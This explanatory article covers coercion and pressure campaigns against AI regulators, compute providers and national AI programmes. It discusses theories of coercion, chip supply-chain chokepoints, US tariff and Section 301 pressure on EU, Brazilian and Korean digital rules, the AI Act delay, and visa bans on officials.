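# Coercion and pressure campaigns against AI regulators, compute providers and national AI programmes

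## What coercion is and why AI is exposed to it

Coercion means threatening or imposing harm to make somebody do, stop or undo something when the choice would otherwise be theirs. States have long used it in disputes over territory, weapons and trade. They now also use it in disputes over who may build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems and which rules those systems must follow.

The pressure falls on three kinds of target. An *AI governance body* is a legislature, regulator, court, standards body or public testing institute that makes or applies rules for AI. A *compute provider* is a firm that supplies the means to train or run AI: chips, chipmaking tools, memory, data centres, cloud services or hosted models. A *national AI programme* is a government-backed effort to build models, data centres or chips in a country or under its control.

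These targets can make different concessions. A regulator can drop a rule, a chip firm can turn away a customer, and a government can cancel or delay a data centre. The harm often falls on people who don't make the decision. A steel tariff, for example, hurts steelmakers, who have no say over a regulator's work, and the coercer counts on them to complain to ministers who do. A coercer can also use one target to put pressure on another, as when a government presses a toolmaker so that a rival country's chip programme runs short of equipment. A *pressure campaign* is a sustained set of measures behind a single demand, even if each measure is lawful and fairly mild on its own.

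### Telling coercion from its neighbours

In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) finds that every coercive exchange has at least three components: a threatened punishment, a demand, and an assurance that the punishment will not come if the target meets the demand. This suggests a practical test, under which a measure is coercive if the target has the power to make a specific decision that would stop the harm.

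Most lobbying is not coercion, because a lobbyist argues without threatening a penalty for disagreement. A borderline case is a firm that tells a parliament it would withdraw its product because a draft AI law would make the product unprofitable. The firm is forecasting its own conduct if that is true, but it is making a threat if the product would still make money and the firm would withdraw it only to make the parliament regret the vote. Outsiders may struggle to tell which it is.

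Bribery works by offering a benefit, and Pauly distinguishes such inducements from coercion. He also points out that scholars tend to count the lifting of sanctions as a reward, when it is the end of a punishment. This distinction matters in a November 2025 dispute described in *US Coercion and EU Responses* (Schild, 2025). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered to deal with American tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the European Union found "a balanced approach" to regulating the digital economy. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the European Commission, called this blackmail. (The dispute was over digital rules in general, chiefly EU laws on large platforms and online content, not AI rules.) Cheaper steel exports were a benefit compared with the situation on the day of the offer, but compared with the time before the tariffs, they were relief from a harm that the same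 government had imposed.

Ordinary bargaining raises the same problem of choosing a baseline. The philosopher Robert Nozick defined a threat as a proposal that makes the consequences of an action worse than they would ordinarily be. Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) describes his example of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves customers worse off than before even though he has only made them a poorer offer. A chip firm that charges more this year is in the same position. If it charges more only to customers whose government has opened an investigation into it, the increase is harder to describe as ordinary commerce.

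Pauly's everyday examples of coercion include library late fees and taxes, and his definition would also cover an EU fine for an AI company, since a fine is a harm with a demand attached. A narrower sense is more useful in disputes between states, and it depends on who is entitled to make the decision under pressure. How a company behaves in a market is partly for that market's lawmakers to decide, through published rules that courts can review. Which laws a parliament passes for its own territory is for the parliament to decide, and the EU's legal definition of economic coercion likewise refers to interference in "legitimate sovereign choices". This distinction is harder to apply to an *extraterritorial rule*, which binds firms or persons outside the country that made it. It is also harder to apply when a rule is said to discriminate. President Trump regards some foreign digital rules as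 aimed at American companies, and on that view the regulator acted against those companies first.

Security measures differ from coercion in a more basic way, because they can work without the target's compliance. Biddle (2020) stresses in *Coercion Theory* that coercion succeeds only if the target decides to comply, whereas "brute force" takes or blocks something directly. A government that bars a foreign supplier from its telephone network for fear of spying gets what it wants whether or not the supplier agrees. Stealing a model or wrecking a data centre is also brute force, unless the attacker uses the threat of more attacks to extract a concession.

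An *export control*, a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign places or persons, may or may not count as coercion. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. American officials called the restrictions a security measure to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programmes. China's foreign ministry called them an abuse of export controls to hold Chinese companies back and preserve American dominance. The two accounts start from different baselines. A refusal to sell takes nothing away if no country is entitled to another's most advanced technology, but it is an injury if open trade is the normal state of affairs.

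The US chip rules of 2022 began as denial, because US officials named no Chinese decision that would restore China's access to the chips. The rules would become coercive once Washington offered to relax them in exchange for a concession. Trump's later threat, which Schild also reports, used the same legal instrument but was coercive from the start because it made an explicit demand. He threatened tariffs and export controls against countries that tax or regulate digital companies in ways he considers discriminatory.

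### The supply chain

AI depends on a sequence of industries, several of which have very few suppliers. A *chokepoint* is a supplier or service that many depend on and few can replace, so whoever controls it can deny others access.

| Stage | What it provides | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Plans for AI processors, and the software to program them | Nvidia (United States) leads by a wide margin; AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei also design AI chips |
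| Chipmaking tools | Machines that print, etch and inspect circuits | ASML (Netherlands) is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns; a handful of American and Japanese firms lead in other steps |
| Fabrication | Finished processors | TSMC (Taiwan) makes most of the world's most advanced chips; Samsung and Intel follow |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States) make nearly all of it |
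| Data centres | Buildings, power and cooling | Many operators in many countries, who nonetheless need the chips above |
| Cloud | Computing power for rent | Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest services; Alibaba and Huawei are large in China |
| Models | Trained AI systems | A few companies control the strongest hosted models; many others are free to download |

Market share is only a rough guide to a supplier's power over its buyers. A buyer who can switch in a week has little to fear from a dominant seller, but one who needs years to qualify a new chip factory is exposed even to a seller with a modest share. As the last row shows, the owner of a hosted model can end a customer's access at once, but nobody can recall a model that a customer has downloaded. Concentration also attracts theft and sabotage. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that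 a small number of private laboratories do most AI development and face threats from states that no company can handle alone.

### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) explains how commercial concentration of this kind becomes a tool of states. It describes the world economy as a set of networks whose nodes are firms and institutions, linked by their dealings with each other. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that are already well connected, partly because a service gains value as more people use it and partly because central firms learn faster. As a result, a few nodes become hubs. Businesses build these hubs to save money, not to create weapons. Once the hubs exist, an individual user can hardly leave, because everyone else would have to leave too.

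Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send each other payment instructions. In 1977 it linked roughly 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. A state with authority over such a hub can read what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*, or shut others out of it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

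Hosting a hub gives a state this power only if the state has legal or physical control over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. In Farrell and Newman's example, the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other countries off. In finance it could do both, as long as its allies agreed.

The conditions Farrell and Newman describe apply fairly well to chips, although chips were not one of their cases and they say only that similar processes seem to be at work in global supply chains. US export law covers some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which supplies the legal means. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each control some of the chipmaking tools, and Farrell and Newman expect states to need one another's help when hubs lie in several jurisdictions. The panopticon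 effect has a counterpart in cloud computing, because providers know who rents their processors and how many each customer rents.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman criticise, took an earlier and more optimistic view. They held that dependence usually runs both ways and that lopsided networks even out as rivals fill the gaps. Chip firms do need their foreign customers' money, and each refusal to sell gives those customers a reason to pay for a substitute. Farrell and Newman accept that networks may change in the longer term and claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term. For AI, the disagreement is therefore about how many years a replacement takes, which is likely to differ between, for example, a cloud contract and an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

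*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) later defined the idea more loosely, as a condition in which an actor exploits its place in a network for a bargaining advantage. Because an actor need not be a state, this definition can include a company that uses its own hub against a government.

### Compellence and deterrence

A state that controls a chokepoint can hurt others, but the effect depends on what the state asks for. The economist Thomas Schelling divided coercion into *deterrence* and *compellence* in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence aims to keep someone from starting something, while compellence, a word he coined, refers to threats that aim to make someone act. For example, a state might use deterrence to stop a government from passing a draft AI law, or compellence to make it repeal the law once passed.

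Compellence is harder than deterrence, and in the studies that Biddle cites it fails more often than it succeeds. Someone who deters can make a threat and wait, because the other side has to move first. Someone who compels usually has to start the punishment and keep it up until the other side yields, so the coercer must be able to bear it too. Compellence also needs a deadline, since without one the target can put off compliance forever. And it needs a stopping point, because a demand to do something, unlike a demand to do nothing, leaves open how much is enough. European officials, for example, could not tell from Lutnick's "balanced approach" which changes to which laws would have been enough.

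Schelling also saw the advantage of slow pressure. In June 1945 French troops held a province in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and they withdrew. Cutting off supplies does little damage on the first day, and no single moment calls for a violent response. Much the same is true of a delayed chip licence or an unrenewed cloud contract, which helps explain why withholding supply is such an attractive way to apply pressure in AI.

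Both kinds of threat require an assurance that compliance will prevent punishment. Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot", gives the other person a choice only if stopping means that no shot follows. Pauly finds several reasons why targets doubt such assurances. The coercer may have further demands, or a second coercer may punish the target regardless. The concession may also reveal something that invites a new threat, as when a government that admits to a secret programme is then asked what else it is hiding.

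### A simple model of the choice

A little algebra shows how threat and assurance work together. Let *K* be the cost to the target of giving in, *H* the harm the coercer threatens, *p* the chance that the harm follows a refusal, and *q* the chance that it comes even after the target has given in. Refusal costs the target *p* × *H* on average. Giving in costs *K* plus *q* × *H*. The target does better to give in when

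*K* < (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

In this invented example, a coercer threatens a government with tariffs that would cost its economy 10 billion euros unless it withdraws an AI law. The government puts the chance of tariffs at 0.4 if it refuses and 0.1 if it withdraws the law (*q*). It will therefore withdraw any law it values at less than (0.4 − 0.1) × 10 billion, or 3 billion euros. Now suppose the coercer breaks its promises to another country, and the government raises *q* to 0.3. The limit falls to 1 billion, so the government would keep a law worth 2 billion that it would have given up before, even though the threat is just as large and believable. To restore the old limit only by making the threat larger, the coercer would have to threaten tariffs costing 30 billion.

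If a target expects punishment to be as likely after complying (*q*) as after defying (*p*), no threat will work, however large. Pauly describes Saddam Hussein reasoning this way in the 1990s, when he told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them. He saw no way to end the sanctions, so he chose to defy.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power raises both probabilities, because a stronger state is more likely to carry out its threat and more likely to make further demands after the target gives in. In the invented example, if both chances rise by 0.2, to 0.6 and 0.3, the limit stays at 3 billion and the coercer gains nothing from the extra power. They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imagined crisis in 2025 in which China demanded recognition of its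 claim to islands that Japan administers. They randomly varied which side was militarily stronger and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam. Greater Chinese power made the threats more believable and the assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. The result supports the mechanism, but the respondents were members of the public judging a military dispute, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a trade ministry.

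Among other simplifications, the model treats the choice as a single event, but a government that yields may become known for yielding. Schild argues that if the EU gave in, this would reward the United States and encourage it to use the same method again. Refusing can therefore be sensible even when *K* is below the limit, because it protects laws that nobody has threatened yet.

*q* only partly accounts for further demands, because each brings a new loss and the first concession may already have weakened the target. Pauly cites the Kingdom of Hawaii, which signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876. Its sugar industry came to depend on American buyers, and when the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. A national AI programme that settles a dispute by committing itself to one foreign supplier's chips and cloud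 services runs a similar risk.

The formula also leaves out domestic politics. It treats *K* and *H* as though the whole country bore them together, but they usually fall on different people. Exporters feel a tariff within weeks and know which officials to contact. The people who would have benefited from an AI rule are numerous, and most will never learn that it was withdrawn. Ministers who hear mainly from exporters may therefore give in when the country as a whole would do better to refuse. They may also refuse when the country would do better to give in, because a foreign threat has made the rule so popular at home that no minister can risk being seen to drop it.

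## Tariff threats and trade-deal clauses against digital and AI rules

Since January 2025 the United States has often used tariffs and tariff threats against foreign digital rules. These measures are part of what *Trump II and Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026) describes as a systematic campaign to deregulate the tech sector in America and Europe.

The pressure tends to build in four steps. American officials list a foreign rule as a trade barrier, open or threaten an investigation into it, threaten tariffs on unrelated goods, and then write any concession they win into a trade deal. Not every dispute goes through all four steps. Most of the disputed rules cover online platforms, digital taxes or online content rather than AI.

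### From a list of barriers to a tariff

Each spring the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade deals for the president, publishes the National Trade Estimate, a list of foreign trade barriers. The March 2025 edition named the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules of conduct for the largest platforms, and its Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and transparency online. In the next edition, USTR (2026) credited the administration's new trade agreements with removing long-standing barriers.

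Outside groups propose entries for the list. ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, proposed the EU's AI Act, the DMA and EU privacy law, claiming that each costs or will cost major American technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry body, also counts AI measures among the barriers it wants USTR to tackle. A listing carries no penalty, but it shows foreign governments which rules Washington may want to bargain over.

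The investigation usually rests on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government investigate and punish foreign practices it finds unfair. Under Section 301(b), the US Trade Representative (USTR) must find that a practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and that it burdens or restricts American commerce, as USTR (2026) explained when it announced tariffs on Brazil. The practice need not break any treaty. USTR asks the other government for consultations, takes public comments, holds a hearing, publishes its finding with a proposed penalty, and takes comments again. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026), findings are due within 12 months. The resulting tariff can apply to goods unrelated to the practice.

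Until early 2026 President Trump could skip all of this. He imposed tariffs by executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for national emergencies, and could change them overnight. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck those tariffs down. BDO (2026), an accounting firm, sets out what the president still had:

- Section 122 of the Trade Act, under which he immediately imposed a 10% tariff on imports from around the world. The law caps the rate at 15%, and the tariff lapses after 150 days unless Congress extends it.
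- Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the basis of the steel and aluminium tariffs, which requires a finding that imports threaten national security.
- Section 301, which has no fixed ceiling but requires an investigation first.

Section 301 is best suited to a dispute over foreign rules because the rule itself can be investigated. But a government that receives a Section 301 threat can usually expect months of hearings before any tariff arrives, and it can use that time to negotiate or prepare its exporters. The ruling therefore made sudden threats less believable, but a tariff that follows a full investigation is probably harder to overturn in court than one that rests on a declared emergency.

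### The European Union

Washington and Brussels interpret their trade deal differently. In July 2025, at Turnberry in Scotland, Trump and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on a 15% ceiling for American tariffs on most European goods. In a joint text the following month, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". *The New Containment Doctrine*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Commission made clear that the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act were not part of the negotiations. In May 2026, however, Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026) reported the Office of the US Trade Representative's position that Brussels still had to deal with non-tariff barriers and regulatory matters under the deal.

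According to *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, on 24 November 2025 EU representatives presented a package of proposals to simplify their digital laws. US Commerce Secretary Lutnick dismissed the package the same day and tied any cut in the 50% tariffs on steel and aluminium to a weaker Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act. The EU kept both laws. A year later, some European products containing steel still faced American duties of up to 50%, according to *Uniunea Europeană respinge noile tarife vamale impuse de Trump*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul.

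American officials have also attacked the AI Act, though mostly without threatening tariffs. In spring 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it "a sweeping regulatory framework for an industry Europe does not yet have". He also said, without making a threat, that it risked putting Europe at a structural disadvantage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Official to Europe*.

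On 25 June the EU gave its final approval to the Turnberry deal. The next day, within days of a demand about AI, Trump threatened "a 100% TARIFF on any and all Goods" from any country with a digital services tax, which is a levy on the local revenue of large technology firms. He added that the tariff would override trade deals, "whether implemented, signed, or not". This account comes from *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes a narrower threat, against EU countries planning new taxes.

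Two days after Trump's post, the State Department said the EU's plans to reduce its dependence on American technology were protectionist and that the way forward on AI and chips was deregulation and cooperation, in a statement carried by the Armenian news site Mitk.am. The department cited the trade deal's provisions on non-tariff barriers, but in the published remarks it named no article of the AI Act and no penalty. Trump's threat concerned taxes. A European official could reasonably have read the two statements together as pressure on AI rules, but neither included an offer to spare Europe a tariff in exchange for amending the AI Act.

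Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU and its members had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory, and that the EU would respond swiftly to unilateral measures. Talks continued, however, and a Commission delegation spent the first half of that week in Washington discussing a possible digital dialogue, with AI, chips and digital trade on the agenda.

Trump's post had two weaknesses as a threat. One day after the EU had completed its side of the bargain, he announced that he might set aside the 15% ceiling, which undercut Washington's own assurances. The threat was also legally weak, because none of the three remaining tariff powers allows an immediate 100% tariff on all of a country's goods without a prior investigation.

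In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. American lawmakers were already asking for a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 24 July Trump said that one would follow and threatened tariffs unless the EU reversed its penalties on American companies. The investigation had apparently not begun by 28 November, when *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a Townhall column in favour of it, called for him to open it formally.

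American pressure has had a clearer effect on digital taxes. In October 2026 The Insider, a Russian news site citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the European Commission was looking for a charge that would raise more from American technology companies without singling them out. Officials told the newspaper that a purely digital tax was unlikely to win support because some governments feared American retaliation. France, Italy, Spain and Austria kept their existing national taxes, although all four face Section 301 investigations, according to the same report. The threats thus did more to discourage a new tax than to remove existing ones, but they did not end discussion of an EU-wide levy. In November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed reopening talks on one, and the State Department objected again, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua's report based on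 *Politico*, *Трамп застеріг ЄС від запровадження загальноєвропейського податку для технологічних гігантів* (2026).

The Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, but Section 301 tariffs do not need a congressional vote. On 25 November USTR announced findings against 14 economies for excess manufacturing capacity. According to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, USTR proposed a tariff of up to 15% on EU goods, rising to 20% if it judges consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. Although the investigation was not about digital rules, the higher rate gives Washington a ready penalty if it decides that the EU has broken its side of the Turnberry deal, which includes the promise on digital barriers.

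The Commission expects the 15% ceiling to hold, according to *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (Frankl, 2026). Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, was less hopeful, saying that neither the Supreme Court nor the voters had changed Trump's aim of using tariffs to force concessions from trading partners. The new tariffs could take effect in January 2027 at the earliest.

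### The clauses that smaller economies signed

Several smaller economies have accepted digital trade commitments that the EU refuses to make. CSIS found nearly identical digital clauses in the agreements that Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia signed with the United States. Each government promises not to impose digital services taxes "that discriminate against U.S. companies in law or in fact" and to make digital trade easier, including by "refraining from measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services".

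A tax that names American companies discriminates in law, but the words "in fact" could also cover a tax that doesn't name them. For example, Washington could say that a tax on every firm with worldwide revenue above a high threshold discriminates in fact if nearly all of those firms are American. The clause on other measures is broader still, and CSIS notes that its vagueness gives Washington wide latitude to decide what counts as a violation.

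These promises do not mention AI, but they could restrict AI laws. Suppose Indonesia required safety tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The law would treat all developers alike, but if most models above that threshold came from American companies, the United States could object that it discriminates against their services. The Indonesian government would then have to weigh the value of the tests against the risk of a trade dispute, possibly before its parliament had voted on the law.

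Only Malaysia obtained a reservation, which confirms its right "to regulate in the public interest". CSIS is unsure whether this gives Malaysia real freedom or only political cover. Switzerland and Liechtenstein accepted narrower wording in their framework deals that covers only "harmful digital services taxes".

The signed clauses are meant to be binding, but none of the six agreements had entered into force when CSIS wrote, shortly after the Supreme Court's ruling. Each still had to pass through the partner country's domestic procedures. Framework deals, such as Thailand's, are not binding, although they usually become the template for a final text. The agreements also leave open how the United States would enforce the clauses and whether a partner could challenge that enforcement at the World Trade Organization.

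Small economies had understandable reasons to sign, because they gained quick tariff relief for exports such as farm products and consumer goods in return for giving up the freedom to pass digital laws that many had no immediate plans for. The court's ruling then removed the emergency tariffs that had given Washington much of its leverage. USTR's November proposals restored a good part of that leverage. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026) lists rates of up to 18% for Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia, and the fallback rate for all three is 25%.

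Thailand faces the same pair of rates, although it had only a framework in spring 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026). Signing a binding agreement therefore brought no apparent reduction in tariffs in this round, and signatories can keep the lower rate only while USTR is satisfied with their conduct.

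| Partner | Digital commitment to the United States | Tariffs proposed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Signed, with a public-interest reservation | Up to 18%, or 25% if USTR is dissatisfied |
| Cambodia, Indonesia | Signed, without a reservation | Up to 18%, or 25% if USTR is dissatisfied |
| Argentina | Signed, without a reservation | None; not part of the overcapacity investigation |
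| EU | Joint promise on "unjustified digital trade barriers" | Up to 15%, or 20% if USTR is dissatisfied |
| South Korea | Framework deal; dispute over a platform bill | Up to 15%, or 25% if USTR is dissatisfied |
| Brazil | No trade agreement of this kind | New duties on some sugar and aircraft, in addition to an existing 25% tariff on other goods |

### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil refused, and USTR announced a 25% tariff on 15 July 2026, a year after opening a Section 301 investigation. USTR had held two hearings and received more than 360 written comments on the proposed penalty. The investigation covered digital trade and electronic payments, but also tariff preferences, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* notes that USTR exempted various farm, aerospace, energy and other products,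 which reduced the tariff's effect on Brazilian exporters and American buyers.

In September 2025 the Brazilian government sent its Congress a bill on competition in digital markets. The bill borrows from the DMA and would create a department to oversee the largest platforms. A committee of the US House of Representatives complained that it would mainly capture American companies. CSIS reports that Brazil had not withdrawn the bill, and concludes that tariff threats are less effective when a government has a lot at stake in a rule and voters support it. The investigation began two months before the bill reached Congress, so it was not simply a punishment for the bill.

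USTR's digital findings on Brazil concerned confidential court orders requiring American social media companies to remove content or suspend accounts, and Pix, an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank both runs and regulates. None of them concerned AI rules. The Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) notes that USTR expressly declined to make findings on a Brazilian Supreme Court decision of June 2025 or on limits to sending personal data abroad.

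Brazil argued that USTR had shown only disagreement with Brazilian policies, not an actual burden on American commerce. It said that Pix is open to foreign firms and that Google's Brazilian payment service had been the largest initiator of payments through it. The US Federal Reserve runs its own instant payment system, FedNow. Brazil also argued that the United States had to take disputes covered by world trade agreements to the World Trade Organization instead of acting alone. USTR imposed the tariff two weeks later.

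Even a Brazilian government eager to settle would have had trouble knowing what to offer. It would have had to satisfy Washington on six subjects, and it cannot simply order its courts to change their rulings. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said he remained open to negotiation but did not say how many of the six problems Brazil would have to fix before the United States lifted the tariff.

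South Korea is a weaker example of resistance. Its proposed Online Platform Fairness Act deals mainly with contracts and transparency between platforms and the merchants who sell on them. According to CSIS, Seoul chose this "fairness" approach partly to avoid a confrontation like the one over the DMA, but American negotiators still objected to the bill repeatedly in trade talks. CSIS cites South Korea, along with Brazil, as proof that tariff threats have limits. However, the Korean bill was still only a proposal when CSIS wrote, and a threat that keeps a bill from passing has worked even if nobody formally withdraws the bill. South Korea also depends on the United States for its security, so it has more at stake in a dispute than tariffs.

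### Whether the rules discriminate

Washington's main argument is that these rules are neutral on paper but fall on American companies in practice. RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), a partisan pro-tariff article, repeats Trump's claim that Europe has taken $15 billion from Apple and more than $18 billion from Google. It also counts €1.59 billion in fines under the DMA alone, all on Apple, Meta and Google. Some European politicians have made it easier to accuse regulators of fining companies to raise money. France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, called the proceeds of a Google antitrust fine "a new revenue stream", according to Townhall.

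Defenders of rules for large platforms usually reply that the rules apply to any large company, whatever its nationality. Brazil makes this argument about its courts in its submission, saying that no Brazilian rule sets a separate standard of liability for foreign platforms and that the best-known firms in the sector just happen to be American. European regulators have also fined Chinese companies, and RedState itself mentions privacy fines of €345 million and €530 million on TikTok. ECFR adds that American competition authorities, like European ones, have found that a few US technology giants hold back new competitors.

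Both sides can be right because they apply different tests. The American test is who bears the cost, while the European and Brazilian test is whether a local firm of the same size, doing the same thing, would face the same duty. The second is the better test of whether a rule is protectionist, although it can miss a threshold that lawmakers set just high enough to exempt a favoured local firm. Velliet advises the EU to avoid even the appearance of discriminatory enforcement.

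By either test, the American complaint is strongest against the parts of Europe's plans for technological independence that would let governments exclude American suppliers from the most sensitive public contracts. Those measures treat companies differently because of where they come from, and their defenders have to justify them on security grounds.

The complaint is weakest against the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These depend mainly on what a system is used for, so a European bank that scores loan applicants has the same duties as an American one. The complaint is stronger against the Act's separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, because American companies make most of those models.

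### Did American pressure delay the AI Act?

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems through an amending law, the AI omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 note in the *National Law Review*, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Washington had called for deregulation, but this alone does not show that US pressure caused the delay.

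The timing suggests that the omnibus was not simply a response to US pressure. ECFR traces it to a September 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who blamed Europe's weak competitiveness partly on red tape and fragmented rules. European companies were also pressing for relief, and von der Leyen told her commissioners to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) was already discussing a "deregulatory pivot" in the EU's approach to AI in May 2025. Lutnick made his demand only after the Commission had drafted the package, and he asked for changes to the DMA and DSA.

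Trump had applied pressure before Lutnick did. In August 2025, three months before the Commission presented its proposal, he threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes, "legislation or regulations", a phrase broad enough to include the AI Act. Of the European causes, only Draghi's report clearly came before Trump's return to office. The push for simpler rules therefore started in Europe, but American threats may have strengthened it.

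Late technical standards were a separate, practical reason for delay. Companies can show that they meet the high-risk duties by following standards that European standards bodies write, but those standards were behind schedule. Without a delay, companies would have had to comply in August 2026, before the standards were ready. The Commission's original proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other guidance. That design fits the aim of dealing with unfinished standards better than the aim of satisfying a foreign government that wanted the duties weakened.

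Washington's most specific demand, backed by the steel tariffs, was for a weaker DMA and DSA. Neither law was part of the AI omnibus, and the Commission used the DMA to fine Google in the same month that the omnibus took effect. If tariffs had been the main cause of the EU's changes, the largest ones should have been to the laws that Washington complained about most. However, a government under pressure may concede whatever is easiest, and European companies already wanted a delay to the AI Act. ECFR sees the omnibus as part of an attempt to appease Washington. If so, Lutnick's dismissal of the package showed that the attempt had achieved little.

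The American and European programmes also overlap. Lexington Institute's *A Provocative U.S. Challenge to the EU for a Tech Reset* reports that Helberg urged the EU to adopt Draghi's recommendations. When a foreign government demands something that many people at home already support, no one can tell from the outcome alone whose argument won. On the available evidence, the delay would probably have happened without American pressure, though that pressure may have helped the officials who wanted a delay. Internal papers showing that the Commission or national governments chose the new dates with tariffs in mind would change that judgement.

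The influence of tariffs on European AI policy is easier to see in what Europe has agreed to buy. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* lists large purchases of American AI chips among the commitments Europeans made to avoid higher tariffs and export controls. These purchases do not change the AI Act, but they will make Europe's own AI programmes more dependent on American suppliers.

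## Sanctions, visa bans and subpoenas against individuals

A government can penalise the people who write, enforce or campaign for a rule instead of threatening a whole industry with tariffs. These penalties do very little harm to the target's country, but they fall much more directly on the people involved in the decision. An official who keeps a case open against an American platform may lose her credit cards or the right to visit a son in Boston, whereas she loses nothing personally by closing it.

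Sanctions against an individual put pressure on her institution in stages. After a government names her, banks, airlines and software firms may drop her as a customer. They often go further than the law requires, because losing one account costs them almost nothing and a breach of sanctions can cost millions. Her colleagues then work out what they have in common with her and become more careful about what they sign, whom they meet and where they travel.

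### What each measure does

A *visa ban* keeps a foreigner out of a country but does not freeze their assets. The main US authority for such bans is section 212(a)(3)(C) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets the secretary of state exclude people whose entry could seriously harm US foreign policy. A matching provision allows the government to deport foreigners who already live in the United States. Congress limited the power to exclude, as Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026). The secretary may not exclude people for opinions or associations that would be lawful in the United States, unless he personally determines that admitting them would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest. He must then notify four congressional committees.

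A *financial listing* puts a name on the US Treasury's sanctions list. The listings discussed below rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Supreme Court stopped Trump's use of that law for tariffs but left intact the president's power to freeze foreigners' property. Americans and American companies must freeze any of the listed person's property they hold and stop dealing with that person. Foreign firms also face risks. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* warns that causing someone else's violation, or supporting a listed person, can lead to enforcement or to a listing of one's own.

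A *legislative subpoena* orders someone to hand over documents or testify. Congress can enforce one against people and firms in the United States, but has little power to enforce one against a foreign official who stays abroad. Subpoenas harm their recipients through legal bills, lost working time and the publication of private correspondence.

### The visa bans of December 2025

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a visa policy against foreigners whom the State Department considers responsible for censoring Americans. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans*, the policy covers officials who "demand that American tech platforms adopt global content moderation policies". An internal memorandum, which Boasberg quotes, extended the policy to immediate family members and gave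 fines on platforms as an example of censorship. The department first used the policy in July 2025, when it revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several of his colleagues and members of their families over the proceedings against former president Jair Bolsonaro.

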